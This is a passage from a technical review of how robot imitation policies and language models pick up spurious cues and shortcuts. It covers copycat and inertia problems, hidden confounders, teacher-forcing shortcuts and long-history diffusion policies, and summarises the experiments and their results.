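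They blame two properties of the collection. Each dataset has little variety, since a laboratory can't easily change its room or camera positions between recordings. The datasets also form widely separated clusters with hardly any overlap, unlike the image collections used to train vision models. A policy can therefore recognise the dataset from the background and predict the task from the dataset.

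For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, Xing and colleagues derive a measure of how strongly viewpoint and task are related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other):

4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is zero and the measure is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the measure falls to 0.33. This improvement is partly an effect of the scale, because the measure is a ratio and only its denominator has changed. However varied each dataset is, the viewpoint still identifies which dataset a recording came from, and this provides one bit of information about the task. The datasets must overlap to reduce that information, and Xing and colleagues' second result shows that the relation between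 viewpoint and task vanishes if the overlap is complete.

Xing and colleagues ran controlled experiments with a simulated robot arm. They trained policies on data that paired one range of camera positions with one set of object positions, and a second range with a second set, then tested them on the swapped combinations. With little variety within each pairing and a large gap between the two, the policies relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. Every type of policy they tried began to succeed as they increased the variety or narrowed the gap, except that a policy without language input gained nothing from more object positions.

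Xing and colleagues also tested a real robot arm running π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence pretrained broadly on robot data. They trained it further (fine-tuned it) on a small new dataset in which one object was filmed from one camera position and another object from a second. When the camera positions were swapped, the model succeeded only 20% of the time. Human raters also scored how far it followed the viewpoint to the wrong task, and gave it 0.6. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, as a "bridge" between the two sets of data. This cut the score to 0 and raised the success rate to 75%. Computer-generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint helped less, with a score of 0.15 and a success rate of 55%.

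In one experiment, more variety reduced performance. Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, so every viewpoint identified a task. The success rate of MiniVLA, a smaller VLA, fell to zero.

Broad pretraining evidently did not protect π0 from a badly designed fine-tuning set. The spoon and coke-can results bear more directly on the scale argument, since those policies learned their shortcut from the large collection itself. None of these experiments varied the length of the history, but they do show that an argument from varied data, like Torne and colleagues' explanation of MEM, has to establish that the same objects and tasks appear in several sources, not just that there are many sources.

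### False cues in models with broader data

General image and language models train on data that is much more varied and mixed together than robot data, so they ought to do better. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 spurious patterns. Even the best models often relied on the false cues. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns that were absent from the fine-tuning data, but it somewhat reduced overall performance. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in text training data similarly produce confident factual errors that persist in larger models.

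Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on standard tests of language understanding after damaging the questions, for example by shuffling the words or deleting every noun. They conclude that the models' remaining accuracy comes from shortcuts in the tests and not from memorised answers. Their strongest evidence comes from 368 new questions that none of the models can have seen. Only a model that reasons before answering did not fit the pattern.

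Damaged questions are a weak test of whether a model prefers false cues to meaning. When the nouns are removed, the model can use only what remains, but it might still have followed the meaning of the intact sentence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say that the result reveals more about the benchmarks than about the models. The image study is a stronger test because the relevant evidence was in the picture, but its models date from mid-2025. Together, these results are evidence against the claim that broad training removes false cues completely. They don't rule out a gradual improvement with scale, and they don't concern long histories.

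### When recordings can reveal causes

In the table's new place, the paint has changed but the pedestrians behave as before. Causality researchers call such a change, imposed from outside, an intervention. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does well under a large enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected result and the best possible one. If regret is zero under every intervention in the range, an observer could reconstruct the causes from the agent's choices alone. When regret is small, the errors in that reconstruction grow in proportion to it.

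This partly supports the scale argument, since training on many environments rewards a model for learning causes. But Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data does not determine. If the dashboard light and the brakes always come on together in the recordings, either could be causing the other. Another million recordings would measure the correlation more precisely but wouldn't show which causes which. A known intervention would help. For example, if lowering the speed limit makes drivers brake more often, and the light then comes on more often too, braking must affect the light.

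Without extra assumptions, observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about what an intervention would do. The theorems also cover only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the world that determines its success, such as classifying a scan. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks where the decision does have that effect, such as driving a car, though their proof doesn't cover rollouts.

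However, recordings can contain interventions, and text contains many. A scientific paper describes what the researchers changed and what happened next, so a language model that reads it gets evidence from an experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested what a model can learn this way. They trained an agent to imitate an expert working with five linked variables, A to E. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The links differed from episode to episode, but D never influenced E in training, even indirectly.

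In the tests, D had the strongest influence on E, a link the agent had never encountered. The agent ran its experiments, found the link and came close to the best possible result. It had learned a method for finding causes. The method requires a history long enough to hold the results of the experiments. It also requires the agent to intervene, and when the agent could only observe, it could not work out the links.

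Explanations helped in another task, where the rewarded object was the odd one out in colour, shape and texture at once, so no number of recordings could show which property counted. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape went by shape when one object was no longer the odd one out in all three properties. Given four worked examples of a similar task, a language model with 70 billion parameters could apply the method to a property that had never been the relevant one, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

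This answers the claim that models trained on fixed data can never learn about causes. But it applies to small artificial systems with few possible experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues stress that hidden common causes remain a problem for passive learners. Most robot demonstrations also contain no experiments. The human operator in the box example already knows how many items are inside and has no reason to check, so a policy that imitates the operator will not learn to check either. A model that does experiment must rely on evidence it has produced itself, which creates other problems.

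### When the answer gives itself away

Training can fail to find the best predictor of the training data, which is a separate problem from the risk that this predictor fails elsewhere. Any probability distribution over sequences can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so a next-token model can in principle represent any task. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) accept this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* but argue that next-token training won't always find the right model.

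Their objection concerns teacher forcing, the usual way of training a next-token model. When the model predicts the tenth token of an answer, it receives the first nine tokens of the correct answer, even if it would have written different ones. Those nine tokens may let the model guess the tenth easily without solving the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary movements.

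They demonstrate it with the path-star task. Several paths of equal length lead outwards from a central point, and each point has a random number. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the numbers of the centre and of the goal, which is the end of one path. It has to write out that path from the centre. If the answer is 7, 12, 40, 31, a model that already has 7 and 12 can find 40 without using the goal, by looking up the connection that starts at 12. Only the first step, from 7 to 12, requires the goal, because several paths leave the centre. The simplest way to find that step is to trace the path backwards from 31.

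Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on up to 200,000 of these graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random, which gives about 20% accuracy with five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first step, nearly all the models followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

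The lookup rule is correct at every step after the first, so it is not a false cue in the ordinary sense, but it does harm indirectly. Once the model has learned the rule, the later steps provide no further training signal, and the model has to learn the whole backward search from one token per example. Training doesn't reward a mostly correct search, because one wrong step makes the answer wrong. More data doesn't remove the shortcut, since the rule works on every new graph too.

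Two changes to training supported this diagnosis. Models trained to write the path backwards from the goal could solve the task, even when trained from scratch. Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the same failure could affect tasks such as story-writing, where an author may need to plan the ending before the beginning, though they did not test this.

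Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, replies that the failure comes from how the task is set up. In Frydenlund's version, small transformers again failed on the standard form of the task, even on graphs of nine points. They often succeeded after any of several modest changes, most of which kept next-token prediction. These included training on paths of different lengths, choosing goals partway along a path instead of always at the end, and training on branching trees before testing on the original graphs.

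According to Frydenlund, these changes all break the problem into smaller versions of itself. With a goal two steps away, the model learns the last part of the search, and a goal three steps away adds one more step. In several of these versions, the models learn the search even though the lookup shortcut remains available, so removing the shortcut is not necessary. In another experiment, models that could already write down the first point of a path still failed to connect it with the last one, even though they no longer had to choose between paths. Frydenlund takes this as a sign that the difficulty lies more in reconstructing a path than in planning.

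The reply refutes the claim that path-star shows next-token training is insufficient in general. It also suggests why varied data might help, since a large collection of real problems contains easy and hard versions of the same task, while the original path-star data contains graphs of only one size. Still, none of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew, and the largest graphs had only five paths of fifteen points. A longer history of correct answers can therefore weaken what a model learns, but it is unclear how often this happens outside such artificial tasks.

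### Cues that reinforcement learning adds

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of for matching recorded text. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that this stage can introduce false cues of its own. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and was rewarded for correct final answers. In each training run, they attached a meaningless label to every question of one kind.

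One label looked like a reference to a web index and appeared only on factual questions, which usually need a search. When Yang and colleagues added it to school mathematics problems that need no search, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. On harder mathematics problems, it rose from 2.7% to 22.6%. Accuracy on the harder problems hardly differed (54.0% and 53.4%), so anyone who checked only the final answers would have missed the change.

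Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, accompanied factual questions in training. When it always did, the cue raised the search rate on the harder mathematics problems by 21.7 percentage points. The increase was about 12 points at 90% and 80% agreement and zero at 70%. At 60% and 50% it was 1.4 and 2.1 points, about the same as in a model that had never seen the cue in training. This looks like a threshold, but they tested only one cue and trained each model only once, so the exact figure may not carry over to other cases.

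The model could easily tell a factual question from a mathematics problem without the label, and that distinction was a perfectly reliable alternative cue. But the reward gave it no strong incentive to use that cue, because an unnecessary search did not lower the reward if the final answer was still right. Log loss would have penalised the model for predicting a search every time the training text contained none. The scale argument relies on that penalty, which is absent when only final answers are rewarded.

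Cues also affected only search, the tool that the model had learned to use well. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in training, while its mathematics hardly improved. Labels that suggested computer code did little to increase the use of Python on factual questions. The meaning of the label mattered too. When Yang and colleagues attached the code labels to factual questions instead, the search rate on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points.

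When training penalised every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary, the label's effect on searching fell to 0.3 points or less. The models also solved more of the labelled mathematics problems than those trained without the penalty.

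## Early imitation experiments in which added history did harm

Robotics researchers distrusted long histories well before large pretrained robot policies existed. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) traces the complaint to 2006, when the builders of an off-road robot noticed that each steering command closely resembled the previous one. The experiments that turned this complaint into a general argument date from 2019 to 2022 and mostly used small networks, each trained to copy a single expert.

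### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested whether extra information could make an imitator perform worse. They used five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations. In MountainCar and Hopper, one network also received the previous action as an extra number, while the other received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, one network saw the previous action printed on the screen as a small digit, while the other saw the unaltered screen.

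Both networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In rollouts, the ordinary policies approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the extra digit lowered both the error on held-out recordings and the game score, so selecting by held-out error would have favored the network that played worse.

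The digit was a planted cue. For evidence about an ordinary history, de Haan and colleagues cited a driving experiment in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames (about 58 hours) of driving by the game's navigation system. The policies received a view of the road ahead and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Some versions of the plan also showed a road map or the car's own past positions.

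| Added to the plan | Held-out prediction loss | Distance between interventions (nothing added = 100) | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 100 | 3.4 |
| Road map | 1.01 | 81 | 4.1 |
| Past positions | 0.83 | 54 | 6.5 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the pattern was similar when the plan had north at the top instead of the direction of travel. Adding the road map, which contains no history, also made the driving somewhat worse, so part of the harm may come from extra input of any kind. Only adding the past positions improved prediction while making the driving worse, and this happened even though Wang and colleagues had regularly disturbed the expert's driving to record how it recovered.

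### Searching for the true causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy treats each input feature as either a cause of the expert's action or irrelevant to it. MountainCar with the added cue has three features (position, velocity and previous action), so there are eight possible sets of causes, which they call causal graphs. They train a single network to act under all eight by hiding random sets of features and giving the network a record of which ones are hidden. After training, choosing a set produces a policy that uses only those features.

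The recordings could not show which set was right. In MountainCar, each feature alone gave between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action. Each added less than 0.03 bits once the previous state and action were known, because those two exactly determine the car's new position and velocity. A standard method for inferring causes from recordings would therefore have rejected all three features, including the two true causes.

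The remedy gets the missing evidence in one of two ways. If an expert is available, the method runs the candidate policies, finds the situations where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. Otherwise, it plays whole episodes with different sets of features and compares the total rewards. Because thirty features have over a billion possible sets, it gives each feature one weight instead of scoring every set separately. It estimates the weights from the rewards by linear regression and tries the features with high weights more often.

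With rewards, the method found the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper, and after tens of episodes it performed nearly as well as a policy without the false cue. Asking an expert questions also helped in both tasks, and it required far fewer expert responses than DAgger, a standard method in which an expert labels the situations the policy encounters. DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to do comparably well.

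The Atari games were harder. Another network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally with each number describing one aspect of the scene. Reward-based search then removed the effect of the digit in Pong and UpNDown, but expert questions did not work. The method depends on having separate features. When de Haan and colleagues blended MountainCar's three inputs by a random rotation, the score after 20 expert questions was −165, compared with −140 without the blending. The method would be difficult to apply to a long video history, which doesn't come as a list of separate features.

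### The copycat problem

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the copycat problem and suggested that it accounts for many reported cases of causal confusion. They expected it wherever consecutive expert actions are similar and the network can infer the previous action from its input. Two camera frames can be enough, because the difference between them shows what the car has just done.

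Copying the expert's last action is very accurate on smooth demonstrations. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds, with ten decisions a second. A policy that copies makes one mistake in 600 decisions, when the light turns green. In a rollout, the same policy repeats its own last action, so it never leaves the light. Recording 50 decisions a second would make copying look even better, with one mistake in 3,000.

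Wen and colleagues tested six simulated robots whose joint velocities they had hidden from the policy. The policy saw either the current joint positions or the current and previous ones. To measure how much a policy copied its past actions, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the prediction errors were smaller for imitators with two observations than for the expert, by a factor of about 3 to 38. Some simulated cheetahs never started moving, and a walking robot fell over because it kept its right knee straight.

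Their remedy splits the policy into an encoder, which summarises the observations, and a decoder, which turns the summary into an action. Wen and colleagues trained an adversary network to predict the expert's previous action from the summary, and trained the encoder to make those predictions less accurate. Consecutive actions are so similar that removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of what the decoder needs. They therefore gave the adversary the correct next action as well, so that the encoder learns to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. They also added noise to the summary and penalised the amount of information in it.

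The table gives the average reward per episode, where higher is better.

| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two observations, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

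Adding a second observation raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, and the small drop for Humanoid is within the variation between training runs. The study is therefore weak evidence that history lowers performance, but better evidence that ordinary imitators fail to use much of the history they get, since the remedy performed better with the same inputs and demonstrations.

In Hopper, using the adversary without the noise raised the policy's mean squared error on held-out expert actions from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but it also raised the policy's reward from 293 to 683. Much of the ordinary imitator's accuracy on recordings evidently came from information that did not help it act. However, the remedy requires the researcher to know the false cue beforehand, and Wen and colleagues had not yet achieved a significant improvement with camera images.

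### The inertia problem

In Codevilla and colleagues' driving experiments, more cars stayed stopped because of low speed readings as the training data grew, but not in every test. On empty streets in an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, 4% of runs timed out after training on 10 hours of driving and 42% after 100 hours. In the same town with familiar weather, timeouts fell from 13% to 8%. Some timeouts may have had other causes. Changing the random seed used in training could also change the success rate by up to 42 percentage points in tasks with traffic.

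Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image. This encourages the network to detect visual signs of how fast the car should go, such as traffic lights and free road. In the unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck. The speed reading stayed in the input throughout, so these experiments compare amounts of data and training methods, not lengths of history.

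### A dispute over the diagnosis

Spencer and colleagues argue that causal confusion is the wrong name for these failures. A confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate, and it misleads a learner that cannot observe it. De Haan and colleagues' imitators had access to everything that influenced the expert, so a flexible enough network with unlimited recordings of every situation would learn the expert's rule by plain imitation. On this view, the imitators failed because they had too little data or an unsuitable network, and feedback from their own actions then multiplied the errors.

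Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor imitation. They got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks. On seven standard simulated tasks, plain imitation of 25 demonstrations came within the expert's margin of error in nearly every case. This favours the scale argument, because if the problem comes from weak models and too little data, improving both should fix it.

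The cure also requires the recordings to cover the situations that the policy reaches in rollouts. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in situations from the expert's recordings. Over T steps, the number of disagreements grows as T²ε in the worst case, but it is at most TCε if no situation is more than C times as common in rollouts as in the recordings. With ε = 1%, T = 100 and C = 3, the policy disagrees with the expert at most three times, compared with at every step in the worst case. However, C can be extremely large if a situation includes the entire history, as in the example of the robot and the box.

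The argument over what to call these problems has not produced a general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the inertia and copycat problems as part of a persistent hazard of imitation learning, whichever name is correct. Apart from repeatedly asking an expert, which is expensive, each problem has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

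### Hidden common causes

Some recordings do contain a confounder. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drone pilot who tries to fly straight in a persistent wind. The wind keeps pushing the drone to the left, so in the recordings a drone that is too far left often moves further left. An imitator that has no information about the wind may learn to steer further left when it is already too far left.

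In a simple version of their model, the pilot steers back half the distance to the intended line at each step. Each gust moves the drone sideways on two consecutive steps, by a random amount with a standard deviation of one metre. The recorded movement is the steering plus the wind. On average, the drone in the recordings moves back only a quarter of the distance, because the gust that pushed it off the line is often still blowing. An imitator that sees the current position will learn to steer back a quarter, however many recordings it has.

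The table assumes unlimited recordings, an imitator that uses a weighted sum of its inputs, and the same kind of wind in use.

| Steering rule | Mean squared error on recordings (m²) | Typical distance from the line in flight (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's own rule | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Learned from the current position | 1.75 | 2.8 |
| Learned from the current and previous positions | 1.43 | 3.1 |

With two positions, the imitator can partly estimate the latest gust, so it predicts the recordings better. In flight, it adds the estimated gust to its own steering while the real gust is also pushing the drone. More history therefore improves prediction but worsens flying, even with unlimited data. Spencer and colleagues' explanation does not cover this case.

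Swamy and colleagues remove the correlation with instrumental variables, a technique from econometrics. The drone's previous position cannot depend on a gust that came later, so their method predicts the current position from the previous one and relates only the predicted part to the recorded action. This recovers the pilot's rule of steering back half the distance. The method uses the previous position only in training, and the finished policy takes only the current position as input.

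In simulations of two running robots, two versions of this method nearly matched the expert with enough data and clearly outperformed ordinary imitation. The method assumes that the disturbance is simply added to the expert's action. It also becomes less reliable when disturbances last longer, because it must then use older positions, which predict the current one less well.

### Training on recordings or on rollouts

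A policy that sees its history can infer some of what the expert knew. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the example of a stop sign that the car's sensors missed but that other cars slow down for. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022), from the same research group, studies such cases and finds that an imitator's ability to use its history can depend on whether it trains on its own rollouts.

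The simplest example resembles a row of five slot machines, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and pulls it 80% of the time, otherwise choosing another at random. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the machine was correct, but it is wrong 30% of the time. The imitator has to work out which machine is correct from all its earlier pulls and signals.

In the expert's recordings, a pull is strong evidence of which machine is correct. The expert pulls the correct machine 80% of the time and any particular wrong one 5% of the time, so each pull multiplies the odds in favour of the machine pulled by 16. A failure signal multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. An imitator trained on the recordings treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them. After a random first pull and a failure signal, its odds in favour of that machine have risen by a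 factor of 16 × 0.43, or about 7. Pulling the same machine and failing again raises them further. In the simulations, this imitator kept pulling its first machine and was right about a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 pulls.

An imitator trained on its own rollouts learns that its own pulls are not evidence of which machine is correct. It uses only the factor of 0.43, so failures make it switch, and it eventually matches the expert. The imitator trained on recordings can also succeed if the signal is reliable enough. When the signal is wrong only 1% of the time, a pull followed by a failure multiplies the odds by about 0.16, which is enough to make it switch. This explains why Swamy and colleagues saw abrupt changes between success and failure when they slightly altered the problem.

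Swamy and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an imitator trained on its own rollouts will match the expert's average performance in the long run. The history must eventually reveal whatever the expert knew, and the imitator must be able to express a policy that uses it. The imitator must also be able to recover from early mistakes with limited loss of performance. For example, a driver can recover from missing a turn but not from driving off a bridge. For imitators trained only on recordings of the expert, the bound on the performance gap adds up errors over the whole run, and in some problems early errors do spoil the rest of the run. Training on rollouts also requires a simulator, an expert who can answer questions, or a safe way to practise.

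The group tested the idea on two simulated running robots that had to reach a target speed. The expert knew the target. In one task the imitator received only a signal of whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and in the other it received the target after 200 steps. Adding the last five time steps to the input reduced the average reward of imitators trained on recordings. With DAgger, the same history caused no sharp drop in reward and eventually brought the policy's actions closer to the expert's. These results modestly support the theorem, since the histories were short and the benefit appeared mainly in how closely the policy's actions matched the expert's.

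Adding a history helped considerably in Wen and colleagues' HalfCheetah task, but it hurt in the version with a hidden target speed. The likely reason is that Wen and colleagues hid the joint velocities, which can be calculated from two positions whether the expert or the imitator is in control, whereas a hidden target speed is easiest to guess from the expert's recent behavior. That clue becomes misleading once the imitator takes over. De Haan and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. When they trained a Hopper policy by matching its rollouts to the expert's, adding the previous action made no significant difference, although the training took about 1,500 episodes.

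### Scale left untested

These experiments show that extra history can harm a small imitation model trained on uniform demonstrations, and that the harm may not appear in the model's error on recordings. Most of them compared no history with a very short one (one action, one earlier observation or five time steps), so the results don't show whether the harm keeps growing as the history gets longer.

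The demonstrations were uniform because each data set came from one automated expert in one simulator. The driving policies learned from up to 100 hours of demonstrations, so data was not always scarce. The robot policies were small networks trained from scratch, and the driving networks were pretrained only on labelled photographs. None of the studies used a large transformer or broad pretraining on video, text and many robots, so none could test the scale argument directly. Researchers returned to the question with newer robot policies in 2025 and 2026, and language agents have shown a related tendency towards repetition.

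## Robot experiments that vary history length and amount of data together

The robot policies of 2025 and 2026 are mostly diffusion policies, whereas many of the small networks in the earlier experiments were regression policies. A regression policy outputs a single action, close to the average of what the expert did in similar situations. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes noise from them in several steps until they form a plausible action. It can therefore go left around an obstacle in one run and right in another, while a regression policy might average the two and hit the obstacle. Diffusion policies also usually predict a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, and carry out part of it before processing new observations.

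Three research groups have trained such policies with longer histories. All three found that a plain history sometimes did harm, but they disagree about how often and why.

### Policies that copy too little

In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne Villasevil and colleagues first checked whether diffusion policies have the copycat problem. They trained a small separate network to predict each action in the trained policies' rollouts from earlier actions, and did the same with the expert's recorded actions. They then divided the expert's prediction error by the policy's. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are easier to predict from past actions than the expert's are, which is a sign of copying.

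On three simulated tasks, regression policies given a history had ratios above 1, as Wen and colleagues' imitators did in 2020. Diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, so their actions were much less connected to their previous actions than the expert's were.

The remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to reconstruct the actions at the time steps in its history from the observations alone, in addition to predicting the next actions. This makes the policy keep information about the previous action, which Wen and colleagues had tried to remove from theirs.

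The table gives success rates in simulation, in percent. Policies with a history received 16 time steps, and policies without one received only the current and previous frames. The last two tasks require memory. In "block return", for example, a robot arm moves a block to the middle of the table and then has to put it back where it was.

| Policy | Push-T | Square | Tool hang | Transport | Block return | Long square | Average |
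|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no history | 67 | 79 | 51 | 60 | 28 | 12 | 50 |
| Diffusion, plain history | 59 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Diffusion, past-token prediction | 62 | 89 | 75 | 67 | 98 | 93 | 81 |
| Regression, no history | 64 | 19 | 14 | 48 | 43 | 0 | 31 |
| Regression, plain history | 31 | 78 | 40 | 51 | 100 | 89 | 65 |
| Regression, past-token prediction | 40 | 74 | 41 | 63 | 99 | 90 | 68 |

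A plain history doubled the regression policies' average success, although they showed the sign of copying. It cut the success of the diffusion policies, which did not copy, by two thirds, so copying can't explain the harm in this experiment. The low ratio isn't enough to identify the cause, because a policy's actions are also hard to predict when it keeps switching between plans or moves erratically after a mistake.

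Adding the past 16 actions to the input did not help the diffusion policies unless they were also trained on past-token prediction. Ordinary training did not teach them to use this information. With past-token prediction, when the policy chose a new action at every time step, lengthening the history from 2 observations to 16 raised success from 2% to 81% on the long square task and from 5% to 51% on the transport task.

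Torne Villasevil and colleagues also tested four tasks on real robots, with 50 to 200 demonstrations per task. Policies without a history succeeded 15% of the time on average, often failing because they replaced the wrong object or miscounted scoops. Policies with a plain history had almost no success on three of the four tasks, typically because they missed grasps or placed objects inaccurately. Policies with past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average.

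### What a longer action chunk teaches

Sobol Mark and colleagues found that a plain history did not ruin their diffusion policies in simulation, and investigated why. In one of their tasks, a robot types the password 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions change in every episode. The policy receives the current observation and four earlier ones, one second apart. The digit after a 1 can be 1, 2 or 3, so the policy can't rely on the last digit alone and has to work out how many buttons it has already pressed.

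Sobol Mark and colleagues trained one policy to predict actions in chunks of 10 and another in chunks of 50. They then trained a classifier on each policy's internal features to predict the number of presses. Both classifiers were accurate on new expert recordings. On the policies' own rollouts, the classifier's error was 7.2 times as high as on the recordings with short chunks and 2.9 times as high with long ones. Short chunks also greatly reduced the success of the policy with a plain history, but made little difference to a policy that received the true number of presses as an input.

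Longer chunks could help in two ways, by changing what the network learns or by making the robot carry out more actions before it predicts again. The first seems to matter a lot here, because a policy that predicted 50 actions but carried out only 10 still did much better than one trained on chunks of 10. Probably the arm's current motion is enough to predict the next few actions, while a longer prediction reaches the next button and so depends on the count.

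*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) kept the length of the prediction fixed at 15 actions and varied how many of them the robot carried out before observing again. Policies with only two frames of history benefited from carrying out many actions, mainly when the expert's choices depended on the past. When the expert used only the current situation, observing again after every action was usually best. With a long enough history, the benefit of carrying out many actions disappeared. *Short-to-Long Distillation* similarly reports that a longer record of past actions can replace long chunks if there is enough training data. For a short-history policy, committing to a chunk of actions partly makes up for missing memory but makes the robot react more slowly.

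### Training on the true task state

Policies with a plain history lose track of the count in their own rollouts, so Sobol Mark and colleagues added a training task in which the part of the network that processes images had to predict the true number of presses. Its predictions became more accurate on unseen expert recordings, but in rollouts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, close to the roughly 14% expected from guessing among the seven possible counts. The policies' success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

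They conclude that the main obstacle is coverage. The extra task supplied exactly the information the policy needed, so a poor training signal cannot explain the failure. The network also did well on expert recordings it had never seen, so it had not just memorised its training examples. But the histories still differed, because the policy misses buttons and tries again, while the recordings mostly show near-expert typing. In such recordings the network can use elapsed time instead of the count, as in the example of the robot and the box, and a training task that uses only those recordings cannot correct this.

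Poor coverage explains well why the extra task did not help, but it explains less fully why the task did so much damage. Both policies learned from the same 600 demonstrations, so coverage was equal, and without the extra task the network still represented the count correctly 86% of the time. Changing the chunk length also changed the result, even with the same data. Poor coverage makes false cues available, but the training objective seems to affect how strongly a policy relies on them.

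The success figures for this task are the share of the seven positions at which the robot pressed the right button. Four of the seven digits are 1, so a policy that pressed only 1 would score 57%, about the same as the policy with a plain history. The fall in accuracy from 86% to 18% doesn't have this problem and is the stronger evidence.

Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) later obtained the opposite result with another kind of extra supervision in *Workspace Models*. They used a vision-language model to mark the parts of past images that matter for the task, and trained an encoder to compress the whole history into a single token from which a second network could reconstruct those parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a diffusion policy on a short run of its tokens. Across three simulated tasks and one real one, this policy succeeded 91.5% of the time, without any additional demonstrations.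 The encoder's tokens had to preserve what the robot had seen instead of just a count, and the policy never received the raw history. Either difference might explain why the supervision helped, but the experiments do not test them separately.

### Keyframes

Sobol Mark and colleagues' own method, Big Picture Policies, shortens the input instead of changing the training task. Once a second, a vision-language model answers a simple question about the camera images, such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug. When the answer changes from no to yes, the system saves that frame as a keyframe. The policy receives the current observation and the keyframes. Failed attempts don't appear in this input, so it looks much more like the recordings.

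The vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer. To prepare the policy for this delay, Sobol Mark and colleagues also hid keyframes from the most recent three seconds during training.

They compared four kinds of policy on a real two-armed robot.

| Task | No history | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
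| Find keys in six drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Swap a mug in a coffee machine | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

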